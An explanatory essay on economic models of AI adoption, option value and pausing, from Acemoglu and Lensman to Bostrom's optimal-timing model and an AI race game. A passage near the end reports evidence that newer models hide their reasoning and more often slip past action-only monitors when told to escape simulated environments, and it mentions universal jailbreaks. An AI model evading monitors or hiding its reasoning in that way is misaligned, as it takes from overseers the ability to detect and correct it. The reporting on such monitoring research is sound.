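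## Economic models of AI adoption and delay, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 researchers and executives signed an open letter asking AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They wanted time to develop and audit safety protocols, so they were arguing for waiting and learning. Economists soon examined this argument with models much like those used for dams and forests. Charles Jones had already asked in 2023 whether faster growth from AI was worth a small probability of human extinction. His answer depended heavily on risk aversion, but his model did not include learning about the danger over time.

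### Learning that comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, added learning about a technology's harms. In their model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one, such as generative AI. The new one improves faster and works in every sector, but a disaster may reveal that it has many harmful uses. If that happens, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back. Their example is secondary schools that adopt chatbots and cannot withdraw them, even after it becomes clear that students learn less.

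Let μ be the probability that a disaster will ever happen, given that none has happened yet. If one is coming, it arrives at a yearly rate of λ. As long as nothing goes wrong, the planner's belief changes according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Each year without a disaster lowers μ slightly. If μ starts at 20 percent and λ is 5 percent, μ falls to about 8 percent after 20 such years and 3 percent after 40.

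Where the damage after a disaster would be at least as large as the new technology's output, a sector should adopt the technology when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The symbols are:

- Q_O and Q_N are the qualities of the old and new technologies, which grow at the rates g_O and g_N.
- α measures how well the new technology suits the sector.
- δ is the damage it would do there after a disaster, per unit of quality.
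- η is the probability that the sector could not switch back.
- ρ is the discount rate.

The left side is the extra output from using the new technology now. The term μλη on the right is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and the sector cannot switch back. The bracketed term is the loss if that happens, which equals the old technology's output forever plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output forever. This is essentially Bernanke's rule for when a firm should invest. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero and the planner would adopt the technology as soon as it was more productive.

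Adoption is gradual because sectors differ in δ. As the planner grows more confident and the new technology improves relative to the old one, the safest sectors adopt it first and the most dangerous last. The pace eventually picks up because, once μ is low, halving it again roughly doubles the damage the planner can accept.

For their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the discount rate at 4 percent and the old technology's growth at 2 percent. The two technologies start out equally good. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck after a disaster, and μ and λ start at the values above. They doubled a survey's median estimate of existential risk, about 10 percent, to get the initial 20 percent, because they also wanted to include lesser harms. Solving the condition sector by sector gives these dates, in years from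 the start:

| Growth of new technology | First sector adopts | Half have adopted | All have adopted | All have adopted if firms decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 18 | 35 | 43 | 31 |
| 3.8% | 9 | 48 | 59 | 40 |

With faster growth, adoption starts sooner but takes longer to finish. It takes longer partly because damage grows with the technology's quality, and partly because when output grows almost as fast as the planner discounts it, most of its value lies far in the future, so a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little of it. In a sector where damage would be three times output, the excess damage from being stuck with the technology is worth 143 years of current output at the lower growth rate and 1,000 years at the higher one.

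That second figure is so large because 3.8 percent is very close to the discount rate of 4 percent. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the same condition gives full adoption after about 36 years with slower growth and 32 with faster growth, so faster growth no longer delays adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman also prove that faster growth speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. The claim that a more promising technology should be adopted more slowly therefore holds only when the damages are large, and the size of the effect depends on the discount rate.

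By waiting, the planner gives up the new technology's extra output, which is zero at first because the technologies start out equal. If the new one were 20 percent better from the beginning and grew at 2.6 percent, the first sectors would adopt it after 3 years instead of 18, and the last after 35 instead of 43.

The last column of the table shows results for firms that count only part of the damage, here its square root. A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore would correct their timing. A uniform tax cannot change the order in which sectors adopt, and that order may be wrong if the activities most harmful to society do little harm to the firms themselves. In that case the regulator can do better by barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date. Both the sector-specific taxes and the ban require the regulator to know roughly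 where the damage would fall.

Throughout, the same planner waits, learns and decides later. Learning does not depend on adoption, because a disaster arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Even if no sector used it, society would still discover the harmful uses, without any loss. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They leave for later work the possibility that early adoption speeds up learning.

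### Learning that requires adoption

Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models the possibility that adopting AI reveals whether it is harmful. He applies to AI an argument that Freeman made about land in the 1980s. A planner chooses what share x of possible uses to adopt in each of two periods. AI brings a benefit b per unit of adoption and, if it turns out to be harmful, damage d. If it is harmful, the probability that the planner finds out before the second period equals the first-period x, so full adoption is certain to reveal the harm and zero adoption cannot reveal it.

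Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 3, the probability of harm is 30 percent, and a payoff next period is worth 0.9 times the same payoff today. AI's expected net benefit is then 0.1 per period, so a planner who could never learn anything would adopt it fully and immediately.

If adoption is reversible, the planner stops after discovering harm. The second period is worth 1 if AI is safe, minus 2 if it is harmful and the planner has not noticed, and zero if the planner has noticed. The whole plan is worth

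0.1x + 0.9[0.7 − 0.6(1 − x)] = 0.09 + 0.64x

This rises with x, so the planner should adopt 100 percent now, which gives an expected value of 0.73. Most of that value comes from what the planner learns.

If adoption is irreversible, a planner who discovers harm must keep the share already adopted and lose 2 on each unit. This happens with probability 0.3x, so the plan is worth

0.09 + 0.64x − 0.54x²

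The best share to adopt is 0.64/1.08, or about 59 percent, and the plan is worth 0.28. Adopting more would make discovery more likely but leave more AI in place after bad news.

Now suppose that a laboratory will detect any harm with a probability of 50 percent, whatever the level of adoption. Gans calls this lab learning and uses it to represent Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption. If adoption is irreversible, the plan is worth

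0.1x + 0.9[0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3x] = 0.36 − 0.17x

The planner should adopt nothing until the results arrive, because waiting with news (W_L) is worth 0.36 and acting now (A) is worth 0.19. Waiting without news (W_0) is worth 0.09, so quasi-option value (W_L − W_0) is 0.27. The planner should wait as long as the laboratory has more than about a 19 percent chance of detecting harm.

| | Adoption reveals the harm | A laboratory reveals it half the time |
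|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Adopt 100% now (0.73) | Adopt 100% now (0.46) |
| Irreversible | Adopt 59% now (0.28) | Adopt nothing now (0.36) |

The same prospects for AI thus justify full adoption, partial adoption or none, depending on how information arrives and whether anyone can undo the decision. The figures follow from the objective functions in the draft of January 2024 (the paper appeared in a journal in 2025). Some of the draft's solutions contain errors. With δ now standing for the discount factor, reversible adoption is worthwhile when the probability of harm is below

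(1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

This is about 49 percent here. The draft has d − δb in the denominator, which would raise the limit to 90 percent and recommend some adoption that loses money on average. For irreversible adoption, the best share is

½ + (b − μd) / [2δμ(d − b)]

when this lies between zero and one and adopting is better than never adopting. The draft's version gives 77 percent instead of 59.

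A pessimistic planner may adopt AI only to learn about it. If the probability of harm is 35 percent, the expected benefit of AI is negative, and a planner who could learn nothing would never adopt it. A planner who learns from adoption should set adoption at about 46 percent, even if adoption is irreversible. If the probability of harm is above about 37.5 percent, never adopting is best. The draft puts this limit at 42 percent because it doesn't compare partial adoption with never adopting.

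Gans does not combine the two kinds of learning, but a regulator would usually have both. If the laboratory has its 50 percent chance of discovery and adoption offers a separate chance equal to the share adopted, x, the best irreversible share is about 19 percent. The result also depends on how much adoption it takes to learn. Without a laboratory, the best share would fall from 59 to 41 percent if the chance of discovery were the square root of x, which would make small trials more informative.

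The case for learning through adoption is strongest for harms that depend on how people respond. A laboratory can test a drug, but a social media algorithm may look harmless at first, and its wider effects appear only when millions of people use it. Gans also suggests preparing to limit harm after it appears, for example by investing in cybersecurity or in ways to authenticate historical records. If adoption is reversible, limiting harm in this way weakens the reason to adopt early in order to learn, because there is less harm to discover and avoid.

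In this model, a single regulator learns and makes both choices. If the regulator waits, it loses the first period's net benefit and, when adoption is the only source of information, the chance to learn.

### Firms that pilot before they commit

A company deciding whether to install AI may instead worry that its system will soon be out of date. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot, or wait. If it pilots or waits, it sees how good the technology has become before deciding whether to deploy it. Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI, and the paper's numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

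The firm's yearly surplus is its skill at using AI multiplied by the quality of the technology. Quality is 1 today and uncertain next year. Skill starts at 0.8, and full deployment costs 2, which the firm cannot recover. Deploying now earns 0.8 at once and raises skill to 1.0, but the installed system captures only part of next year's improvement. A pilot costs 0.12 and earns nothing immediately, but it raises skill to 1.2. If the firm waits, it spends nothing but forgoes the surplus it would have earned.

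| Expected quality next year | Share of improvement captured | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

If expected quality rises from 1.8 to 2.4 and the system captures only 20 percent of the improvement, the value of deploying now rises by 0.11 and the value of a pilot by 0.61. Better prospects for AI can therefore be a reason to delay full commitment. The firm should deploy now only if the system captures at least 48 percent of the improvement in the first case and 73 percent in the second. A modular system, whose owner can replace the underlying model without rebuilding everything else, is more likely to reach those levels.

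Greater uncertainty about next year's quality, with the same average, raises the value of piloting and waiting, as it does for other options, but does not raise the value of deploying now. A firm that has run a pilot and expects quality of 1.8 gains about 0.09 from seeing the actual quality before it decides.

In Fisher and Hanemann's forest example, a pilot revealed whether development was harmful. Tewari's pilot instead adds a known amount of skill, while news about the technology arrives independently of the pilot. The model also includes no damage to anyone outside the firm. It supports trying AI on a small scale before a costly installation, but it doesn't show that small trials will reveal dangers to the public. It also doesn't justify every pilot, since a trial whose lessons become obsolete with the next AI model adds cost without adding much skill.

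### Counting the deaths during a delay

The models discussed so far measure the loss from waiting in output, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures it in lives in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence would prevent most of those deaths.

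His model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful launch would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them an average of 1,400 more years, while a failed launch would kill everyone at once. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of failure was below about 97 percent.

People can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let p be the initial risk and r the continuous rate at which it falls. The yearly death rate is m₀, or 1/40, before the launch and m₁, or 1/1,400, after a success. A launch at time t gives each person an expected

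(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − pe^(−rt))/m₁

years of life. The first term covers life before the launch, and the second the chance of surviving until then and through it. The best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

or immediately if it is already lower. The table gives the best delay for different initial risks, with the risk at which to launch in the last column.

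| Yearly fall in risk | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | Launch when risk is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None | None | 97% |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years | 31 years | 69% |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 3% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 1% |

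The paper lists 14.3 years where the table has 31, but the paper's formula gives 31.4. Delays are short when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. They are longest when the initial risk is high and research is slow but still useful.

If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, launching now gives each person an expected 700 years of life, and waiting 9.4 years gives about 910. However, 21 percent of people now alive would die during the wait. The gain comes entirely from postponement, as when a firm delays building a factory because construction is getting cheaper. None of it is quasi-option value, because the risk falls on a schedule that everyone knows in advance, so nobody learns anything that could change the launch date.

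Other assumptions can change the answer greatly. With an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the best plan is to launch at once. If people also discount future years of life at 3 percent, the best plan is to wait 29 years, because discounting makes centuries of extra life worth much less. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, launching at once is best again.

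### A pause before deployment

Bostrom's practical advice comes from a version in which safety research speeds up once researchers have the actual system to study. He distinguishes the time needed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he treats as the threshold, from any later pause before full deployment. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about four months, then 25 percent for the next year, then slowly. This version includes the 3 percent discount rate, the better quality of life and some aversion to risk.

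The best pause in this scenario is about nine months if the initial risk is 20 percent and 1.3 years if it is 50 percent. If the decision-maker could also choose when to reach AGI, the best plan in both cases would be to skip the five years and pause for 1.3 years once the system existed. With an initial risk of 50 percent, this means deploying the system with about a 26 percent chance that it kills everyone. At an initial risk of 80 percent, it would be better not to hurry. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

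In a further version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and the decision-maker learns from tests. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The decision-maker launches sooner after passes and later after failures. Testing lengthened the average wait in four of eight scenarios and shortened it in the other four. In one scenario, it cut the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raised the average risk at launch, but still left people better off because it separated fairly safe systems from very dangerous ones.

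The gain was never more than 3.6 percent of expected welfare, partly because the tests in the model are infrequent and imprecise. Bostrom adds that the tests' value depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. He also considers the possibility that the people in charge are always healthy and fairly young. They could then wait decades, and their replacements might do the same, like the successor who never opens the mine. A planner who expects this cannot treat a pause as temporary.

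### Objections to Bostrom's model

The most important assumption in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that only people alive today count, and only through the length and quality of their lives. In the online discussion, one critic objected that people also want their children to have happy lives and want the world not to end. Another argued that the same reasoning would have told every earlier generation to risk humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one part of a more plausible ethical view would imply, not endorsing that part as the whole of ethics. He added that concern for children favours a later launch, while concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one.

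The reply has some merit, but this assumption affects the result much more than most of those the paper varies. Suppose extinction would also deprive future people of 14,000 years of life for each person alive today, ten times what each living person gains from a successful launch, and that waiting does these future people no harm. With an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay rises from 9 years to about 39. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that even very long delays could be best for someone who gave future generations full weight. The case for short delays therefore applies only to the interests of people alive today, and only if AI would extend their lives enormously.

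His defenders replied that most people and governments care far more about the living than about distant generations. That may be true, but people can care less about future generations and still care whether humanity goes extinct, whereas the model requires indifference to extinction once everyone alive has had their share of life.

Bostrom accepts that a real pause may not resemble the one in the model. It could drive research into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban. Computing power could also build up during the pause and lead to sudden progress when it ends. He thinks these problems are less likely if a leading developer pauses by using up part of its lead than if a government imposes a moratorium, because the developer's pause ends when a competitor catches up. For these reasons, he says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

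### Rules made before anyone knows whether safety research works

Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator who, unlike Bostrom's planner, doesn't know how fast safety research lowers the risk. The regulator wants to promise a ceiling on the hazard, which is the chance per month of permanently losing control of AI. The regulator also wants to promise that no stage of development will come more than 12 months late, because a rival might otherwise take the lead. The rules must be set before the regulator learns how productive safety research is, and both promises must hold at any productivity that the regulator cannot rule out.

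The figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies every later hazard by e^(−S). Without this knowledge, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so S must reach at least the natural log of that ratio, about 4.05.

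If the laboratory used all its computers for safety research, and that research were as productive as the group's figures imply, the work would take 17.2 months. The regulator has at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 allowed by the deadline. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as the figures imply, no rule can satisfy both promises.

A simple plan works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as expected. The laboratory spends the first 12 months entirely on safety, then carries out the same development it would have done at full speed. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. At that minimum productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers get no service until month 30 and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five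 years. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the expected level, 7.5 months of initial research would be enough, and customers would lose only 4.1 percent.

The ceiling alone gives little protection, since a laboratory that stayed at it for all 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The plan has a much lower chance because its hazard is far below the ceiling for most of that time.

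Slowing AI development can increase the risk of catastrophe. Some of the risk comes from each advance in capability, and some from each month that a dangerous system operates. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that limits the share of computing power used for development leaves the number of advances unchanged but adds months of exposure. In Gan's example, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

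Gan also tests Bostrom's advice to pause late. If safety research is equally productive throughout and its results keep their value, a 12-month pause works best at the start and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. Starting later is clearly better only if stronger systems make research much more productive and earlier findings also lose value. When productivity triples and half of the early knowledge becomes useless by the end, the best time to start is after about nine months, but the gain is small, with a 27 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 30.

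In the model, the laboratory learns how to make AI safer, but the regulator never finds out how well the research is working in time to change the rule. The regulator's choice therefore has no quasi-option value, although better evidence before that choice would be very valuable to customers. The model also assumes that the laboratory obeys the rule, that outsiders can measure the hazard, and that the danger ends when development stops.

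A rule that responds to new information would restore some of the value of learning. Gan cites Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), who found that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee when nobody knows how society will learn about a technology's dangers.

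## Whether the assumptions hold for irreversible AI deployment

The case for waiting in the forest example assumes that the planner cannot replace the forest, can learn about it while it stands, controls it alone, and will make the later choice by the same standard. A company releasing an AI model, or a government deciding whether to allow the release, differs from the planner on all four points. Some of these differences weaken the case for waiting, and others strengthen it.

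### What a developer can take back

A trained AI model is essentially a large file of numbers, called its weights. A developer can publish the file, or keep it on its own servers and offer customers access. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Anyone who downloaded them can copy them, run the model privately and retrain it, for instance to remove its safeguards. If Moonshot later discovered a serious danger, it could take down the download but could not recall existing copies. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can correct the model, refuse a customer or switch it off.

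A developer can host a model now and publish its weights next year, but it cannot go back to hosting alone after publishing them. Krutilla noticed the same asymmetry in the choice between preserving a canyon and damming it. To see how much this matters, suppose a model has the same payoffs as the forest, with 10 at first and then an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 80, and the developer learns which it will be between the two payoffs.

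| Choice today | Response to bad news | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | None possible | 20 |
| Host the model, users can leave easily | Withdraw it at a cost of 5 | 57.5 |
| Host the model, institutions depend on it | Withdraw it at a cost of 60 | 30 |
| Wait | Never deploy it | 50 |

Hosting is better than waiting as long as withdrawal would cost less than 20, the same limit as for restoring the forest. If people can learn about the harm only by using the model, as Gans assumed, waiting is worth just 10, which strengthens the case for hosting. In that case, a hosted trial is the pilot project, and the separate decision to publish the weights can wait for its results.

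The third row is the difficult one because nobody chooses a date on which to become dependent on a system. A hospital stops maintaining its old software, then stops training staff to work without its replacement. The developer can still switch the model off, but the cost of doing so rises. Acemoglu and Lensman's schools that cannot give up chatbots are in this position. A regulator could require important institutions to keep a working alternative. In the numerical example, keeping the cost of withdrawal at 5 instead of 60 is worth 27.5, so the regulator could justify spending a good deal on this requirement.

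Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo what it did while it was running. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, applies Arrow and Fisher's argument to acts that people carry out entirely on computers but cannot take back, such as publishing a court sentence or executing a $500 million trade. Li concludes that AI systems designed to maximise expected value will commit too early, because they treat each decision as a single calculation. The examples are good, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A planner who compares whole plans, including the plan to wait, is also maximising expected value, and in the forest example that planner waits. The mistake is leaving the later choice out of the calculation, which an AI system might or might not do. The examples do show that a service can be easy to switch off even though many of its actions are permanent.

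There are two reasonable objections to treating published weights as a special case. The first is that if a competitor will publish an equally capable model in six months, withholding this one prevents only six months of harm. This objection is weak when the model is well ahead of the others, and every laboratory can make it about its competitors, so all of them might publish for that reason. The second objection is stronger. Published weights let outside researchers study a model without the developer's permission, which may speed up learning, although a developer could provide some of the same benefit by giving researchers privileged access to a hosted model.

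### What delay forecloses

If we wait a year before deciding whether to clear a forest, the forest is still there. Waiting a year to deploy AI causes permanent losses, some of which Bostrom's model measures in lives. A year's delay in restricting AI may also be irreversible, because restrictions could become impossible to enforce.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, make this argument for a treaty led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips,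 worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

Inspectors could verify such a treaty because training the most advanced models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a small number of suppliers. Scher and colleagues expect verification to become harder as chips spread, supply chains widen and AI starts to speed up its own development. A fixed limit on training operations also permits more capable models each year as algorithms improve.

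If Scher and colleagues are right, governments are in what Fisher and Hanemann called a critical period, their last chance to act, so the prospect of learning strengthens the case for acting now. But that claim needs evidence about how quickly verification will become harder, and Scher and colleagues themselves describe the pace of progress as volatile and uncertain.

They also list the drawbacks of a halt. It would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, impose losses on industry, risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors and open some paths to authoritarian control. Governments could repeal the treaty and resume training, so a halt is more reversible than a superintelligence that nobody can control. But they could not recover the lost years, and they might not be able to dismantle the powers they had created to enforce the treaty. As in climate policy, both choices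 are partly irreversible, and a planner has to compare the sizes of the losses.

### Who receives the news

In the forest example, waiting is worth 50 only because the planner sees the news before deciding. The developer of an AI model holds much of the evidence about it, including training records, internal test results and customer usage logs. A government that waits learns only what it can find out itself or what developers tell it.

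Governments have become better at finding weaknesses in AI systems. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading systems before and after release and works with developers to fix the weaknesses it finds, according to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. It also measures how long its testers need to discover a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. The government reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that this time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, although the testers could still bypass every system's safeguards in some way. This is the kind of independent learning that Arrow and Fisher had in mind, because a public body discovered something important about AI models without having to wait for criminals to discover it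 first.

The AI Security Institute's more recent report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), is less encouraging. Developers often use one AI system to monitor another by having it read the other's actions and written reasoning. According to the report, several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Newer models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when testers ask them to. When testers told models to break out of weakly secured simulated environments, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The Institute thinks no other method can yet fully replace readable reasoning.

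The Institute had predicted in May 2026 that oversight would probably erode unless somebody intervened. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the December findings, that some of the properties are weakening faster than they had anticipated. They also mention recent incidents in which AI systems did not behave as their developers intended, including one during the Institute's own testing.

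How much does this reduce the value of waiting? Suppose a safe model always passes its tests before release, while the tests catch a harmful one with probability d. With the forest's payoffs, waiting for the tests is worth

10 + 40d

and deploying at once is still worth 20. The planner should wait if the tests catch more than a quarter of harmful models. Tests can therefore become much less reliable before waiting stops being worthwhile, but its value falls from 50 to 30 if they catch only half.

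Poor tests do not always justify deploying. If the possible loss were 120 instead of 80, deploying at once would have an expected value of zero. A planner whose tests caught fewer than one in six harmful models should then refuse to deploy even a model that passed.

The Institute's findings also suggest that waiting resembles leaving the forest alone only if it lets researchers keep studying the same system. Oversight is weakening with each new generation of models rather than with the passage of time. A laboratory that holds back a finished model for six months gives researchers more time to study it. If the laboratory spends those months training a successor, they will have to test a system that may be harder to read. A government that postpones its decision while development continues could end up knowing less about the latest models than it knows about today's.

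Good evidence helps only if it reaches someone who can use it. A developer that learns of a danger to the public has the same incentives as the mining company that kept the profits while the towns suffered the floods. The Institute's trends report is meant to inform decision-makers but makes no policy recommendations, so its value depends on what governments and companies do with it.

### Whether anyone can wait alone

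A government might have all the evidence it wanted and still be unable to wait, because someone else would deploy first. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries agreed to pause but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. Rivals also reduce the value of waiting to build a mine, but a rival's mistake in deploying AI could ruin everyone.

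That exception might make a pause possible. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose once between racing towards superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. Whoever wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the system, a figure they base on surveys of experts. Whoever wins after pausing has no such risk but develops AI more slowly. The payoffs to each state are

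- 1 if it wins and the system is safe
- 1 − W if its rival wins and the system is safe, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1
- −C if either of them loses control

Catastrophe costs both states C, whoever caused it. Let P be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. Let σ stand for uncertainty about the technology. The higher it is, the less a lead or extra speed affects who wins. Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where B is 0.15/σ. If its rival pauses, a state does at least as well by pausing too when

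C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P) − 1

If its rival races, it should still pause when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)(1 − P) − 1

The second condition is harder to meet because a state that pauses alone gives its rival a large advantage and remains exposed to the rival's accidents. The next table applies both conditions to each state, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. An outcome is stable if neither state could gain by changing its own choice.

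| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9: both racing and both pausing are stable | C above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3: both racing and both pausing are stable | C above 4.3 |
| 88% | C below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6: the leader pauses and the other races | C above 3.6 |

Roussel and colleagues call the outcome in which both states race "Preemption" and the one in which both pause "Safe Harmony". When the two states are evenly matched and C is 5, each prefers a mutual pause to a mutual race but will race if it expects the other to. They call this "Trust", because the outcome depends on what each side believes about the other. In the last row, which they call "Subversion", the leader is far enough ahead to slow down, while the other state races because it sees this as its only chance.

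A smaller prize makes a pause easier. If W falls to 0.7, the two thresholds for evenly matched states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty about the technology also makes a pause easier, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide who wins. With σ at 0.2, the thresholds are 0.8 and 2.2.

The algebra supports the main claim, that a pause can be in a state's own interest, and the thresholds are not very demanding. A government that thought catastrophe more than nine times as bad as victory was good would pause even against an equal rival that was racing. Roussel and colleagues treat C as the crucial variable, but the risk matters just as much. If racing gave the same speed advantage at a 1 percent risk instead of 15 percent, the thresholds for evenly matched states would be about 38 and 171. Governments that agree about how bad a catastrophe would be may therefore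 still disagree about whether to pause, because they estimate the risk differently.

Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that followed as evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control. In one poll, 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This is good evidence of public concern, but it does not measure how a government would weigh catastrophe against victory, and Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates. Their interpretation of the trend calls for more caution than their algebra because two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a ban.

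The larger difficulty is that the game is better understood as a choice between careful and careless development than as a choice about whether to wait. Each state chooses once, and if both pause, one of them still wins, with no delay and no risk of catastrophe. Neither learns anything that could change a later choice, so pausing has no quasi-option value. If a pause postponed the benefits of AI, or left some of the danger in place, C would have to be higher to justify it. If the states could learn during the pause whether superintelligence was safe, pausing together might be worth more than it is in the model.

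Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a real race would involve many moves over time. They expect that more competitors would make a pause harder to sustain, and they note that governments facing elections may not act in their country's long-term interest. The model stops when the first state succeeds, but a losing state might carry on and cause the catastrophe itself.

### Whether later decision-makers will choose well

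If the states pause and learn something, the value of the pause still depends on whether whoever ends it acts on what was learned. In the forest example, if there is a probability r that a successor would open the mine despite bad news, the value of waiting falls from 50 to 50 − 40r. Philosophers have debated how large r might be in the most extreme case, the decision whether humanity should continue to exist.

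William MacAskill argued in 2014 that people should prevent human extinction even if they suspect it would be good. A future with humans will contain suffering as well as happiness, and some moral views imply that the suffering matters more. But extinction is irreversible and the stakes are enormous. If humanity survives, people can expect to understand ethics better in a few centuries, and they can still choose to die out later.

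His illustration assumes an 80 percent chance that creating a new person is bad and a 20 percent chance that it is equally good. If humanity survives for another two million years, there will be about 200 trillion more people. Given these beliefs, immediate extinction is better than certain survival. But if 300 years of research would settle the question, waiting is better than immediate extinction. It has an 80 percent chance of adding 30 billion lives that should not have existed and a 20 percent chance of gaining 200 trillion that should, so the expected loss is 24 billion lives and the expected gain is 40 trillion. Almost all the value of waiting is quasi-option value, because waiting 300 years and learning nothing would be slightly worse than extinction now.

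This argument makes the same assumption as the forest argument about who decides later. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an extract from a master's thesis in philosophy, identifies that assumption as the weakest part of the argument and credits Brauner and Grosse-Holz with making the same point in 2018. Later generations can use the option only if they can change course and want to. Generations that are wise, powerful and well coordinated will probably have created a good future already, so they will rarely need it. In the futures that people have most reason to fear, someone powerful is cruel, careless or unable to cooperate, or humans have lost control to AI, so nobody is likely to end those futures for moral reasons.

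In the forest example, the objection is that r is highest when the news is bad. Suppose that in 40 percent of all possible futures, officials will go ahead whatever they learn. If such officials are equally common in good and bad futures, r is 0.4 and waiting is worth 34. If they appear only in bad futures, r is 0.8 and waiting is worth 18, which is less than the 20 from acting at once. Later decision-makers are equally good on average in both cases.

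The objection reduces the option value of survival but does not remove it. Even critics who press it accept that wise successors would still have some harm left to prevent. Those successors may also discover facts or arguments that change which outcomes seem worst, including that the universe already contains suffering only they could relieve. And if most people come to believe, after long reflection, that creating good lives matters greatly, the future is likely to contain more of them. The critics, who do not recommend extinction, conclude that people should also work to improve the future humanity will have if it survives, and not assume that its later inhabitants will correct every mistake.

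The objection is weaker against a short pause in deploying AI than against MacAskill's argument. After two years, mostly the same governments and companies would be in charge, and they could still refuse to deploy AI. They would lose that ability if they deployed a system they could not control, which is a reason to wait. Their willingness to refuse is less certain, because bad news about AI is most likely to come when competition is fierce and laboratories are secretive, which is also when officials tend to ignore warnings.

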